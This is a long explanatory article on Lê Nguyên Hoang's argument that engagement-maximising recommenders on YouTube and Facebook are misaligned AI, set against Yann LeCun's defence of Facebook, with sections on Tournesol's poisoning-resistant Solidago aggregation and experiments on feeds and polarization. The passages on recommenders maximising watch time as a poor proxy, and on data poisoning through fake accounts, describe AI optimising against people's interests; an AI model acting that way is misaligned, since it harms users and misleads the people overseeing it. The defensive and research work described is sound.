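# Lê Nguyên Hoang and Yann LeCun on recommender algorithms and AI safety

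## The two researchers and the record of their exchanges

A recommender algorithm chooses and orders what each user of a platform such as YouTube or Facebook sees. Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician with a popular YouTube channel, argues that these algorithms are already a dangerous form of artificial intelligence (AI) and that the companies running them downplay the danger. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, was chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company, until late 2025. He has publicly defended Facebook's record, and he dismisses warnings that AI will cause a catastrophe. The two men disagree about how much harm social media's algorithms do and about which dangers count as AI safety problems. There is no sign so far that they have argued about either question with each other.

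### Lê Nguyên Hoang

Hoang graduated from the École Polytechnique in France, earned a doctorate in mathematics at Polytechnique Montréal and did postdoctoral research at MIT. He then moved to EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. According to the speaker's biography in SICT Doctoral School's *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, he worked there as both a researcher in the security of AI algorithms and a computer science communicator.

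The second half of that job fits his other career running Science4All, a French-language YouTube channel with more than 220,000 subscribers, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang*. Many of its videos cover information manipulation and the mathematics of recommendation. In *Science4All*, a short guide for people learning about AI, Waag rates them as more technically ambitious than most French-language material on the subject.

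He has also written several books. *The Equation of Knowledge* is about Bayesian reasoning, the mathematics of revising beliefs as evidence comes in. *Turing à la plage*, written with the computer scientist Rachid Guerraoui, is a popular introduction to computing. *Le fabuleux chantier*, written with El Mahdi El Mhamdi, explains AI safety to readers with no technical background. While they were preparing the book, Hoang discussed it under the username len.hoang.lnh on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Commenters there persuaded him and El Mhamdi to change the title. The title of a later book with Jean-Lou Fourquet, *La dictature des algorithmes* ("The dictatorship of algorithms"), reflects his criticism of the platforms.

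Hoang's forum profile describes him as an "AI Alignment and Safety researcher". He applies the concepts of AI safety to YouTube and Facebook, rather than attacking the field from outside as some critics of the technology companies do. He also has his own project to promote, since he cofounded and runs Tournesol, a non-profit platform that recommends videos based on its contributors' judgments.

### Yann LeCun

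LeCun was born near Paris in 1960 and finished his doctorate at the Université Pierre et Marie Curie in 1987. According to Facebook AI's company biography, *Yann LeCun*, he joined AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey after a postdoctoral stay in Toronto. He became a professor at New York University in 2003. His best-known early work was on convolutional networks, a type of neural network that learns to recognise images. Banks used them in machines that read cheques. On *Yann LeCun's Home Page*, LeCun estimates that one system he helped develop read about a tenth of all cheques written in the United States.

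For years, most AI researchers showed little interest in such methods. The methods are now the basis of almost all AI, and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Introducing LeCun in their published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), James Manyika calls him one of the field's "godfathers". Since the award, Hinton and Bengio have become prominent advocates of the warnings about AI that LeCun rejects.

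Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, picked LeCun in 2013 to bring AI to the company. LeCun joined that December and kept a part-time chair in New York. He directed Facebook AI Research (FAIR) until 2018, when Jérôme Pesenti took over its management and LeCun continued as chief AI scientist. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving to form a startup (Ngo, 2026, *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*). He is executive chairman of the startup, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), which is in Paris. It works on "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. LeCun thinks they are a better route to human-level intelligence than large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language.

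These dates affect how much weight to give his statements. When LeCun defended Facebook in 2021, he was one of its senior employees. Since leaving, he has spoken as the head of a company with its own commercial bet on where AI is going. Hoang also has a stake in the debate, through Tournesol, but these interests don't make LeCun wrong or Hoang wrong about YouTube.

### What LeCun's laboratory controlled at Facebook

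Journalists at the time attributed the design of Facebook's feed to people other than LeCun, the company's most famous AI scientist. In the subheading of her MIT Technology Review investigation, *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, Karen Hao (2021) referred to Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who led AI work at Facebook, as "the man who built" the company's algorithms. In a passage reproduced in The Next Web's *Facebook AI boss Yann LeCun goes off in Twitter rant* (2021), Hao attributed the company's choices to Zuckerberg's desire for growth, which Quiñonero Candela's expertise had "supercharged". She added that Facebook's leadership had repeatedly weakened or halted efforts to clean up misinformation because they would have undermined growth.

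On Hao's account, executives decided what the company would pursue, and Quiñonero Candela's team supplied much of the technology. In this passage she gives FAIR, LeCun's research laboratory, no part in either. LeCun himself distinguishes research from products. In a post from late 2023, preserved in a collection on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, he wrote that work with a horizon of three, five or ten years needs stability, adding that he was "talking about research, not product development". In another post from that autumn, in a second Hugging Face collection, he wrote that public interest in the first Llama, Meta's large language model, had "convinced the Meta leadership" to release Llama 2 openly. His superiors therefore seem to have made the final decision even on a matter so close to his own work.

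The laboratory was never completely separate from the product, though. An episode of The Robot Brains Podcast is titled *Yann LeCun explains why Facebook would crumble without AI*. In his March 2021 posts, LeCun credited "the latest AI breakthroughs" with helping Facebook to detect hate speech in many languages, so AI research did reach users through the systems that moderate the feed. His home page also lists him as a vice president of the company. The evidence shows that LeCun was a senior figure with a stake in Facebook's reputation, which he chose to defend, but not that he created its recommender or set the recommender's goals.

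### The terms in dispute

Recommendation is easily confused with moderation, which removes or restricts posts that break a platform's rules. Recommendation decides which of the millions of remaining posts people will see. *Les algorithmes des plateformes*, a document from Enssib, the French national school for librarians, dates Facebook's use of recommendation to 2006 and Twitter's to 2016. It also cites the scholar Romain Badouard, who considers this kind of power historically new because platforms control who sees what without controlling who may speak.

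Hoang's complaint is mainly about recommendation, whereas much of what LeCun wrote in Facebook's defence in 2021 is about moderation: removing fake accounts, hiring moderators and detecting hateful posts. A company could moderate well and still run a harmful recommender, or the reverse.

A recommender needs a measurable quantity to increase, and platforms have often chosen engagement, meaning user activity such as clicks, watch time, comments and shares. Engagement is easy to record, and platforms collect enormous amounts of it, but it is ambiguous. A person may watch a video to the end because it is useful, because it is infuriating, or because it started automatically late at night, and the recorded watch time is the same in each case.

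Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people would want on reflection, rather than a poor stand-in for it. Slides from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, list several definitions, including one from a research survey in which aligned systems "behave in line with human intentions and values". If engagement is a poor stand-in for what users or societies want, then a recommender that maximises it is misaligned in the ordinary technical sense, however simple its task looks. Hoang's use of the term rests on this reasoning. When LeCun wrote about alignment in autumn 2023, he described a process of gradual refinement in which customers and regulators would press companies to get rid of unaligned systems. He was describing what he expected of AI in general and did not mention recommenders.

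AI safety is the wider field of work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm that is happening now and a possible future loss of human control. In public argument, people often use the phrase only for loss of control, so a sentence such as "AI safety fears are exaggerated" doesn't cover Facebook's feed. The disagreement between Hoang and LeCun comes partly from this difference in usage, but they also disagree about the facts.

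### The direct record

A search found no replies by Hoang or LeCun to each other, no remarks by either man about the other, and no transcript or press report of a conversation or debate between them. The search did not cover Hoang's books, videos, radio interviews, or posts on X (formerly Twitter), which are the most likely places for a remark about LeCun, so it cannot rule out that such exchanges or remarks exist.

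The surviving record is a series of general statements, some of which fit together well enough that a reader could mistake them for a conversation. The earliest is from a 2019 interview Hoang gave to the French magazine Usbek & Rica. In the extract published by Kaufmann (2019) in *L'attention est devenue le nouveau pétrole*, he described Instagram as a business that sought attention more than profit, and said the same of YouTubers. Instagram belonged to LeCun's employer, but the remark was about the company and did not mention LeCun.

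Hoang's forum comments from around that time name Google, Facebook and Twitter, but they are milder towards the companies than the title of his later book suggests, and they do not attack LeCun, Facebook's chief scientist. Hoang wrote that *Le fabuleux chantier* urged firms like Google and Facebook to organise the discussion of AI ethics and to share their dilemmas, and that "in a sense, they already started to do so". In February 2020 he credited the companies with "a lot of measures" towards more ethical algorithms.

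The closest thing to a question and answer between Hoang and LeCun dates from early 2021. On 18 February, Hoang gave an online lecture, *Recommendation Algorithms as a Fantastic Opportunity for Good* (2021), in a Montreal series on AI ethics. Its announcement listed harms that people had linked to recommenders, including misinformation, polarization and addiction, and described the lecture as a more hopeful argument about what the same algorithms could do. On 12 March, LeCun wrote on Twitter that rising polarization was a uniquely American phenomenon and that he blamed "cable news and talk radio". He was arguing with Karen Hao and others about her article, which had appeared the day before, though out of context his comment reads like a rebuttal to Hoang. The Next Web's account of the quarrel does not mention Hoang.

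In autumn 2023, LeCun argued in a post that human feedback for open-source language models should be "crowd-sourced, Wikipedia style", and asked who wanted to build the platform for it. Tournesol was already collecting human judgments from volunteers, though about videos. The post does not mention Tournesol, and no answer from Hoang is known. In another post that autumn, prompted by an 1849 article on the vice of reading novels, LeCun wrote a joke in the form of a line of computer code. It listed things that people have accused of destroying the minds of the young, with social networks near the end, after novels, the waltz and television and just before chatbots. The joke shows how he regarded one familiar kind of complaint about social media.

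LeCun's silence about Hoang is a little surprising, since TIME's profile *Yann LeCun* describes him as sparring with anyone he disagrees with. "I could stay silent, but it's not so much my ..." he told the magazine. Many of his disputes with other people are on record. The forum LessWrong hosts *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, which preserves an exchange between LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity. The 2023 posts show LeCun answering the physicist Max Tegmark more than once and accusing the heads of rival AI laboratories of frightening governments. They also mention a debate on AI safety at a festival in New York, where the other speakers included Tristan Harris, a former Google employee well known for criticising how social media compete for attention. Harris is probably the closest to Hoang in outlook among LeCun's documented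 opponents.

There is little to read into the gap. LeCun's known opponents mostly have a large following in English or influence over governments, while Hoang has addressed much of his work to a French-speaking public. LeCun may never have come across the argument, or may have seen it and had no interest in answering. Hoang usually criticizes companies and their algorithms, and seldom individual scientists. He was still doing so in 2026, after LeCun had left Meta, in *The addictive design of social media under fire from regulators*, which discusses European action against TikTok and a Californian lawsuit against Meta and YouTube.

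Readers therefore have to piece the dispute together from what each man has published or said to other people. If LeCun does not answer one of Hoang's arguments, he has not conceded it, because there is no evidence that anyone put it to him. The same applies if Hoang does not answer the claims about polarization that LeCun made against Hao.

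## Hoang's case against engagement-driven recommendation, 2018 to 2022

Hoang had worked out most of his argument before LeCun's quarrel with Hao in March 2021. He made it in a 2018 paper on AI alignment, in posts and comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, and in an article on public health written with two colleagues. Many of his readers worried mostly about AI that didn't exist yet, and he wanted them to pay attention to YouTube.

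### From reach to harm

Hoang's argument starts with the share of viewing that comes from algorithmic recommendations. His usual figure is that recommendations account for 70% of views on YouTube. It comes from Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, who spoke on a panel at the CES electronics show in January 2018. Mohan was referring to time rather than views, and a correction to CNET's *YouTube's AI is the puppet master over most of what you watch* (2018) puts the share at more than 70% of viewing hours. People were then watching about a billion hours a day, according to Quartz's *YouTube's recommendations drive 70% of what we watch*, so recommendations accounted for about 700 million hours a day.

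The figure comes from YouTube and is almost nine years old. It also doesn't show what people would have watched without recommendations, since someone who follows a weekly series may well start the new episode from one. But if half of those hours would have gone to the same videos anyway, recommendations would still account for 350 million hours a day.

Hoang (2018), in *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment*, wrote that YouTube's recommender maximises watch time, and he expected harm from maximising almost any such indicator. He cited Goodhart's law, which holds that an indicator stops being reliable once people aim for it. Schools judged by exam grades end up teaching to the exam, and researchers whose careers depend on publication metrics learn to game them. Outsiders cannot inspect YouTube's objective, so the claim about watch time is partly an inference. It is consistent with Mohan's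 remark in CBS News' *CES* (2018) that mobile sessions lasted over an hour "because of what our recommendations engines are putting in front of you".

A better objective would not be enough on its own, because creators adjust their videos whenever a platform changes its algorithm, much as website owners rewrite pages to rank higher in search results. A measure of quality that works when introduced may therefore stop working once people know about it. On the forum, len.hoang.lnh described recommenders as working in a "Byzantine" environment, a term from distributed computing for systems in which some participants may behave arbitrarily or maliciously.

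The last step in Hoang's argument is that recommenders can bury important subjects under everything else they promote, without anyone having to censor or contradict them. He called these subjects "mute news". In a later comment he borrowed the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a "risk factor", arguing that a deadly pandemic would be harder to fight if everybody were following political scandals. This is the hardest part of his argument to test, because someone first has to decide which subjects deserve attention.

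Hoang's boldest and least supported claims were about the scale of this harm. The 2018 paper claims that recommenders indirectly cause thousands of deaths. In a forum post in early 2020, he used measles, which killed 140,000 people in 2018, to argue that such a number was plausible. He reasoned that if better information could have prevented only a tenth of those deaths, better recommendations could save tens of thousands of lives. A tenth is 14,000 deaths a year, and that fraction was an assumption.

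Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi were more careful in their public health article, *Recommendation Algorithms, a Neglected Opportunity for Public Health* (2020). They conceded that misinformation can spread without a recommender's help, as when *Hold Up*, a French conspiracy documentary about COVID-19, went viral on Vimeo and through shared extracts. They were more interested in what recommenders could do for health. In one experiment they cited, 65% of teenagers who had read about the social risks of obesity chose a healthy snack, against 55% of those who had read about the health risks. Recommenders are good at finding out which message suits which person. However, the experiment used brochures rather than a recommender, and they also cited a trial in which France's "five fruits and vegetables" advertisements made teenagers' food choices worse.

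### Why he calls it alignment

Most of the 2018 paper is about human-level AI. Hoang thought it reasonable to give it at least a 1% chance of arriving by 2025, and a few pages later at least 10%. The fact that it didn't arrive doesn't refute odds that low. His second argument was for readers who didn't care about AI safety, and it didn't depend on when or whether human-level AI would arrive. He wrote that YouTube's recommender already influenced an enormous audience, and that aligning it, instead of letting it maximise watch time, could encourage people to think critically or take climate change seriously.

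Hoang, writing as len.hoang.lnh, offered readers who did fear future AI an argument from their own premises. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's capability and its goal are independent, so a superhumanly capable machine might have making paperclips as its only goal. Choosing videos sounds as harmless as making paperclips, but Hoang wrote that anyone who believes the thesis should not judge "the capability of an algorithm by the simplicity of the task".

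This removes one reason to think recommenders are safe, but it gives no reason to think they can plan or act in the ways that make people fear advanced AI. Hoang's evidence for such abilities was that companies had put far more money and computing power into recommenders than into GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Spending is a weak guide to general ability, and the comparison has become less convincing as companies have invested heavily in language models.

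Hoang wrote in the forum post that he cared about present-day alignment because he saw it as the most effective way to improve the odds of aligning far more powerful systems later. He argued that engineers, managers and politicians would find a problem they could already observe more persuasive than a speculative one, and that working on it would give researchers practice. That practice would include persuading a large company to change a profitable algorithm, which he thought might be as hard as the technical work.

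### The objections on the forum

The post presented short-term alignment as the greatest priority of all, a claim that effective altruists usually expect to see supported by a comparison with other causes. They commonly rank causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would produce. One commenter replied that Hoang had shown the subject was plausibly worth working on, but not that it mattered more than other causes. The commenter argued that global health already had proven remedies that didn't depend on better recommenders, and that campaigns aimed at companies might do more for animals. Another reader downvoted the post for making such a large claim without that analysis.

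Hoang answered that the problem was at least as large in scale as any other cause, since recommendations shape the beliefs and habits on which the other causes depend. He called tractability "the harder point to estimate". He thought a near-perfect recommender was technically far out of reach, but that many small changes would probably help, and that the platforms' recent measures suggested pressure on them worked. He also mentioned an earlier attempt to score the problem on the usual three criteria, made with little confidence in the numbers, which he took as a sign of how neglected the question was. That may be so, but low confidence is as compatible with a small benefit as with a large one. He never estimated what a given amount of money or work would achieve, so the objection stands.

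Another commenter pointed out that Hoang's examples of good recommendations, such as videos about animal suffering or the long-term future, promoted effective altruism's own causes. Socialists and libertarians could make the same case for promoting theirs, and the average meat-eater probably doesn't want to see slaughterhouse videos. I think this is the most fundamental objection in the thread, and Hoang's replies there don't address it.

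A system aligned with what people would want on reflection can recommend things they don't want now. This also allows its builders to substitute their own views.

### The Facebook experiment

When the first commenter asked for numbers, Hoang cited a 2013 Facebook experiment. He wrote that Facebook removed 10% of negative posts from some users' feeds and 10% of positive posts from others', with a control group. After a week, he said, the first group was posting more positive content and the second more negative content.

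The study, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), became notorious because Facebook had not asked users for permission. The journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the company's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

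The experiment ran from 11 to 18 January 2012 and involved 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. In one arm, the software hid some positive posts by users' friends, and in the other, some negative ones. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out on a given viewing, depending on the user's ID number. Hidden posts stayed visible on the friend's own page and could appear in the feed later.

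Each arm needed its own control group, for which the software hid a similar share of posts at random, because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones. Hiding a tenth of each therefore removed different amounts of the feed. Kramer and colleagues then measured the percentage of positive and negative words in people's own updates. The table shows the differences from the control groups in percentage points, with Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations, in brackets.

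| Posts hidden | Positive words written | Negative words written |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 (d = 0.02) | +0.04 (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 (d = 0.008) | −0.07 (d = 0.02) |

The largest change was one fewer positive word per thousand. Its effect size, d = 0.02, is a tenth of what psychologists conventionally call small. Kramer and colleagues admitted that the effects were small but argued that they add up, because at Facebook's size in early 2013 even a d of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

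Hoang therefore got the direction of the results right but several details wrong. The year was 2012, there were two control groups, and 10% was the bottom of a range that went up to 90%. The last error matters most because it makes the intervention look weaker and the response more impressive. On the forum, he also left out the effect sizes. The public health article repeats the 10% figure but says that behaviour changed only "slightly".

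Hoang replied that a redesigned recommender could change the whole feed, and for much longer than a week. This is reasonable but extrapolates from the experiment. Word counts are also weak evidence of how people vote or what they believe about vaccines, which later experiments on feeds and polarization came closer to measuring.

A result that Hoang didn't mention supports his case more strongly. People whose feeds lost positive posts later wrote 3.3% fewer words, and those whose feeds lost negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. A company that wants activity therefore has a reason to keep emotional posts in the feed, although these figures suggest that positive posts sustain activity more than negative ones do.

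### Tournesol

If nobody should decide alone what a recommender ought to promote, one option is to ask many people. Hoang told VentureBeat, for *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, that he and some friends had spent a year of their spare time building a platform to do that, called Tournesol (French for "sunflower").

In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) started from data poisoning, the corruption of an algorithm through false or hostile data. Recommenders learn from what users do, and anyone can create user accounts. The paper's rule is that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted", which Hoang later applied to large language models. The team saw a need for a large and secure collection of human judgments about what algorithms should recommend, and believed none existed.

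Contributors pick two YouTube videos and move a slider towards the one that more people should see. They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, including reliability, clarity and whether a video encourages better habits. The team chose comparisons over star ratings because people use rating scales differently. With star ratings, a mathematics video with strict reviewers could get a lower reliability score than a sloppy video with lenient ones.

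To guard against fake accounts, Tournesol trusts people with an email address from an institution where nobody can easily create thousands of addresses, such as EPFL or the World Health Organization. Gmail addresses don't qualify. The team acknowledged that this shuts out most potential contributors, so members can also vouch for one another.

### How Solidago combines the judgments

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes in full the system that Tournesol has used to compute its scores since September 2023. For each contributor, the system finds the video scores that best explain that person's comparisons. If someone strongly prefers A to B and slightly prefers B to C, A scores well above B, and C a little below B. Judging a video more favourably can never lower the score it gets from that contributor.

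Trust starts at 1 for people with an approved email address and spreads through vouching, with some lost along the way. A fully trusted member who vouches for one newcomer gives them about 0.13, and one who vouches for five gives each of them 0.08. A member can directly give newcomers no more than 0.8 in total, so vouching for a thousand fake accounts gains them little.

Solidago bases voting rights on trust, but it also gives some weight to people with no trust. On each video, the total weight it grants beyond the raters' trust cannot exceed 2 plus a tenth of their combined trust. If ten fully trusted people and a hundred people with zero trust rate a video publicly, the hundred share a weight of 3, or 0.03 each, while the trusted group has a weight of 10. Private ratings count half as much as public ones because outsiders cannot audit them.

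The scores also need a common scale, because one contributor may have compared only excellent videos and another only poor ones. Solidago uses up to 100 of the most active, sufficiently trusted contributors as a reference and adjusts everyone else's scores to theirs using the videos both have compared.

Then it has to merge the scores, and a single hostile contributor could badly distort a simple average. If three contributors score a video 10, 12 and 14, the mean and the median are both 12. If a hostile fourth contributor enters −1000, the mean falls to −241, but the median falls only to 11. A score of minus one million would still leave the median at 11.

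Solidago builds on the median and adds a brake. In the simplest case, where the individual scores carry no uncertainty, the merged score is the value of *m* that minimises

$$\frac{m^2}{2L} + \sum_u w_u\,|x_u - m|$$

Here $x_u$ is contributor *u*'s score for the video, $w_u$ is their voting right, and *L* sets how far one unit of voting right can shift the result. The sum alone would give a weighted median, but the first term keeps the result near zero until enough people have voted.

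Tournesol sets *L* at 0.1. With one full voting right each, the three honest contributors in the illustration produce a merged score of 0.3. Each person has the same influence however extreme their score, so the hostile contributor lowers the merged score by exactly 0.1, to 0.2. On the site's scale of −100 to 100, the displayed score drops from about 29 to 20.

In practice, Tournesol sets a video's score below the median, at roughly the level that four fifths of the voting weight would match or exceed. As a result, a video that nearly everyone finds good can outrank one that half the contributors love and half detest.

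In tests with simulated users, a tighter cap on influence made the scores more resistant to attack, but a looser one made them more accurate when most users were honest. According to the 2021 paper, no algorithm can protect against a majority of malicious sources. The mathematics also leaves open the forum's question about whose values count. Tournesol's contributors are volunteers, and its email rule gives an initial advantage to people who belong to recognised institutions.

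### Size and results

By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of some 35,000 videos, according to Hoang and colleagues. The audience for the resulting recommendations looks smaller. The Tournesol browser extension, which places them on YouTube's home page, had 1,707 Firefox users in May 2026. Chromeboard's *Tournesol Extension* listed more than 4,000 Chrome users in early 2026.

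It is unknown whether those people watch better videos as a result, because no study seems to have compared what people watch, or what they know and believe afterwards, with and without the extension. Hoang and colleagues reported that several active users thought Solidago interpreted their judgments better than the previous system had, but they had not surveyed users systematically. Tournesol has shown that volunteers can score tens of thousands of videos through a public and fairly tamper-resistant procedure, but YouTube still decides what its own recommender maximises.

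## LeCun's defence of Facebook from 2021 and the evidence on it

Hoang had to infer from the outside what YouTube's recommender maximised, but Hao could ask people who had worked on Facebook's for her article of 11 March 2021. Facebook had invited her to look at its AI work the year before, and she also interviewed current and former employees, many of whom insisted on anonymity. Within a day LeCun was attacking the article on Twitter. In his posts he defended Facebook's record on political polarization and in Myanmar. In 2024 he denied that misinformation was Meta's business model.

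### Hao's account of the feed

Facebook's engineers regularly trained new models, for example to change the order of posts, and tried each one on a small share of users. If a model reduced engagement too much, they discarded it. Hao's source was Krishna Gade, the engineering manager for the news feed from 2016 to 2018, and Hao wrote that the process was still the same in 2021. If people react more to inflammatory posts, models that promote those posts will pass the test more often, even if nobody at the company likes outrage.

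In a 2016 presentation, a company researcher said that Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. A company task force set up in 2017 found a correlation between maximising engagement and polarization, and proposed fixes such as suggesting a wider range of groups. It acknowledged that some of its ideas were "antigrowth", and Facebook did not adopt most of them. A former Facebook AI researcher who joined in 2018 told Hao that "study after study" by his team had confirmed that models built to maximise engagement increase polarization.

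This evidence is useful because these people had data that outsiders lacked. But Hao gave no sample sizes or effect sizes for the former researcher's studies, so readers cannot judge how large the effect was or how well the team had ruled out other causes. The 64% figure has the same weakness as YouTube's 70%, because some of those people would have found the groups anyway.

LeCun told Hao that her piece was "full of factual errors and incorrect assumptions of ill intent". According to *Social Engagement vs. Social Good*, a summary on the education site DeepLearning.AI, he objected to her account of how Facebook ranks content, Quiñonero Candela's role and how his group operates. In the posts that The Next Web reproduced, he doesn't say what he thought she got wrong about ranking. Two weeks after publication, the article carried corrections about a policy executive's use of a fairness tool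 and the date an engineering director had joined the company. Neither correction affects her argument about the feed. That argument didn't depend on ill intent either, because she blamed the pursuit of growth.

### Is rising polarization American?

LeCun blamed cable news and talk radio for a rise in polarization that he called uniquely American. He wrote that the rise had begun before Facebook existed, and that many other countries had become less polarized in the past decade although "they use FB just as much".

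LeCun had respectable support at the time. A June 2020 draft of *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2020) compared nine rich democracies over four decades. Polarization had risen fastest in the United States and had fallen in five of the others. The economists thought this fitted causes more distinctive to the United States, such as partisan cable news, better than causes common to many countries.

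The final version supports LeCun's defence less. Boxell and colleagues expanded the comparison to 12 countries and 149 surveys. They measured affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Someone who rates their own party at 80 out of 100 and the only rival at 30 has a gap of 50. In countries with several parties, the larger rivals count for more. The average American gap grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020.

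Over the whole period, the American trend was still the steepest, at 5.6 points a decade. Switzerland's was 5.1, though with only six surveys, and France, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand had smaller rises. The trend was downward in Japan, Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany. After 2000, however, it was upward everywhere except Britain and Germany, and Britain's was almost flat. Most of these later estimates are rough, because every country but Germany had between three and seven surveys. Only the American rise and the German fall after 2000 are statistically distinguishable from no change.

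LeCun was right that the United States stands out, but "uniquely American" is too strong. He was also right that the rise began before Facebook, which launched in 2004. Before 2000, the American gap was already widening by 2.8 points per decade. After 2000, it widened by 9.3 points per decade, but Facebook's growth was only one of many changes in that period.

The evidence for LeCun's preferred explanation is weak. Polarization tended to rise more in countries that gained more private 24-hour news channels, but the correlation was not statistically significant, and the main comparison had no measure of talk radio. Growth in the share of people getting news online showed no significant correlation either, which gives LeCun some support. Rising polarization was most clearly associated with polarization among politicians. Boxell and colleagues dropped the remark about cable news from their final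 abstract and warned that 12 countries are too few for firm conclusions about causes.

If Facebook is equally popular in Germany and the United States and only Americans have grown more hostile, that shows only that Facebook alone isn't enough to cause hostility. It could still increase hostility in a country with two entrenched parties and a partisan press.

### The experiments on Facebook and Instagram

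Experiments that change the feeds of randomly chosen users can give better evidence of cause and effect. Academics ran several with Meta during the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one with more than 20,000 consenting users on Facebook and more than 20,000 on Instagram. From late September to late December, some of them had a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual algorithm. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content, and on Facebook less uncivil content, but Guess and colleagues detected no change in affective polarization.

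Two related experiments gave similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) describe cutting the content that Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months. Among 23,377 users, this had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarization. Princeton's school of public affairs summarised the other experiment in a news release (Princeton SPIA, 2023). A random subset of 23,000 Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months. They saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but their opinions did not detectably change.

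These results are the best evidence for LeCun's side, and they concern his own company's products. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues later pointed out a problem with them in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). During the chronological-feed experiment, Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed, which it called "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. The comparison group was therefore using a version of the algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual.

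Bagchi and colleagues estimated from a separate Meta dataset that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the emergency measures may explain a good part of the algorithm's apparent advantage.

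The criticism weakens the finding on polarization less, because Bagchi and colleagues measured which news people saw, not how they felt about their opponents. An editor at *Science*, which published the experiment, said no correction was warranted, according to a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta said it had been open with the researchers. Still, the experiment can't show what the ordinary Facebook feed would have done in those months.

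A deeper limitation of all three experiments is that they changed the feeds of a small group while politicians, publishers and everyone else went on writing for the normal algorithm. If politicians learn from an engagement-based feed that insults spread further, people in the treatment group still read the insults. Milli and colleagues (2025) made this point about Guess and colleagues' design in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In their own survey of Twitter users, posts chosen by the engagement algorithm left readers feeling better about their own side and worse about the other than posts from a chronological feed did. The survey measured reactions to single posts, and those reactions may not last.

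### What happened on X

Researchers later found ways to alter feeds without a platform's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension that rearranged the posts on X before users saw them. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence, and flagged those with at least four.

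The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of normal feeds and seven of altered ones. Of the 1,256 participants, 727 were in a trial that pushed flagged posts far down the feed and 529 in a trial that inserted extra ones, each with its own control group. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a preprint, reports that people who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide, with a plausible range for the warming of about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, but the two shifts were similar in size. Three quarters of participants hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

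This experiment shows that the content of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents. It doesn't show that X's own algorithm had been making them more hostile, because the baseline was that algorithm rather than a feed without one.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. 4,965 people completed the study. Neither feed had a significant effect on affective polarization. Political opinions changed only among people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. On a combined index of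 political views, they became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative.

Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. People new to it began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. Only 1,206 people had already chosen the chronological feed, and they may also differ from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

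This matters for Facebook because Guess and colleagues had tested only the effect of turning the algorithm off. Almost everyone in their study had already used it for years. If Facebook's algorithm had influenced whom those people followed and which groups they joined, three months of chronological posts might not have undone that influence. The result from X makes this explanation plausible for Meta but doesn't show that it is true.

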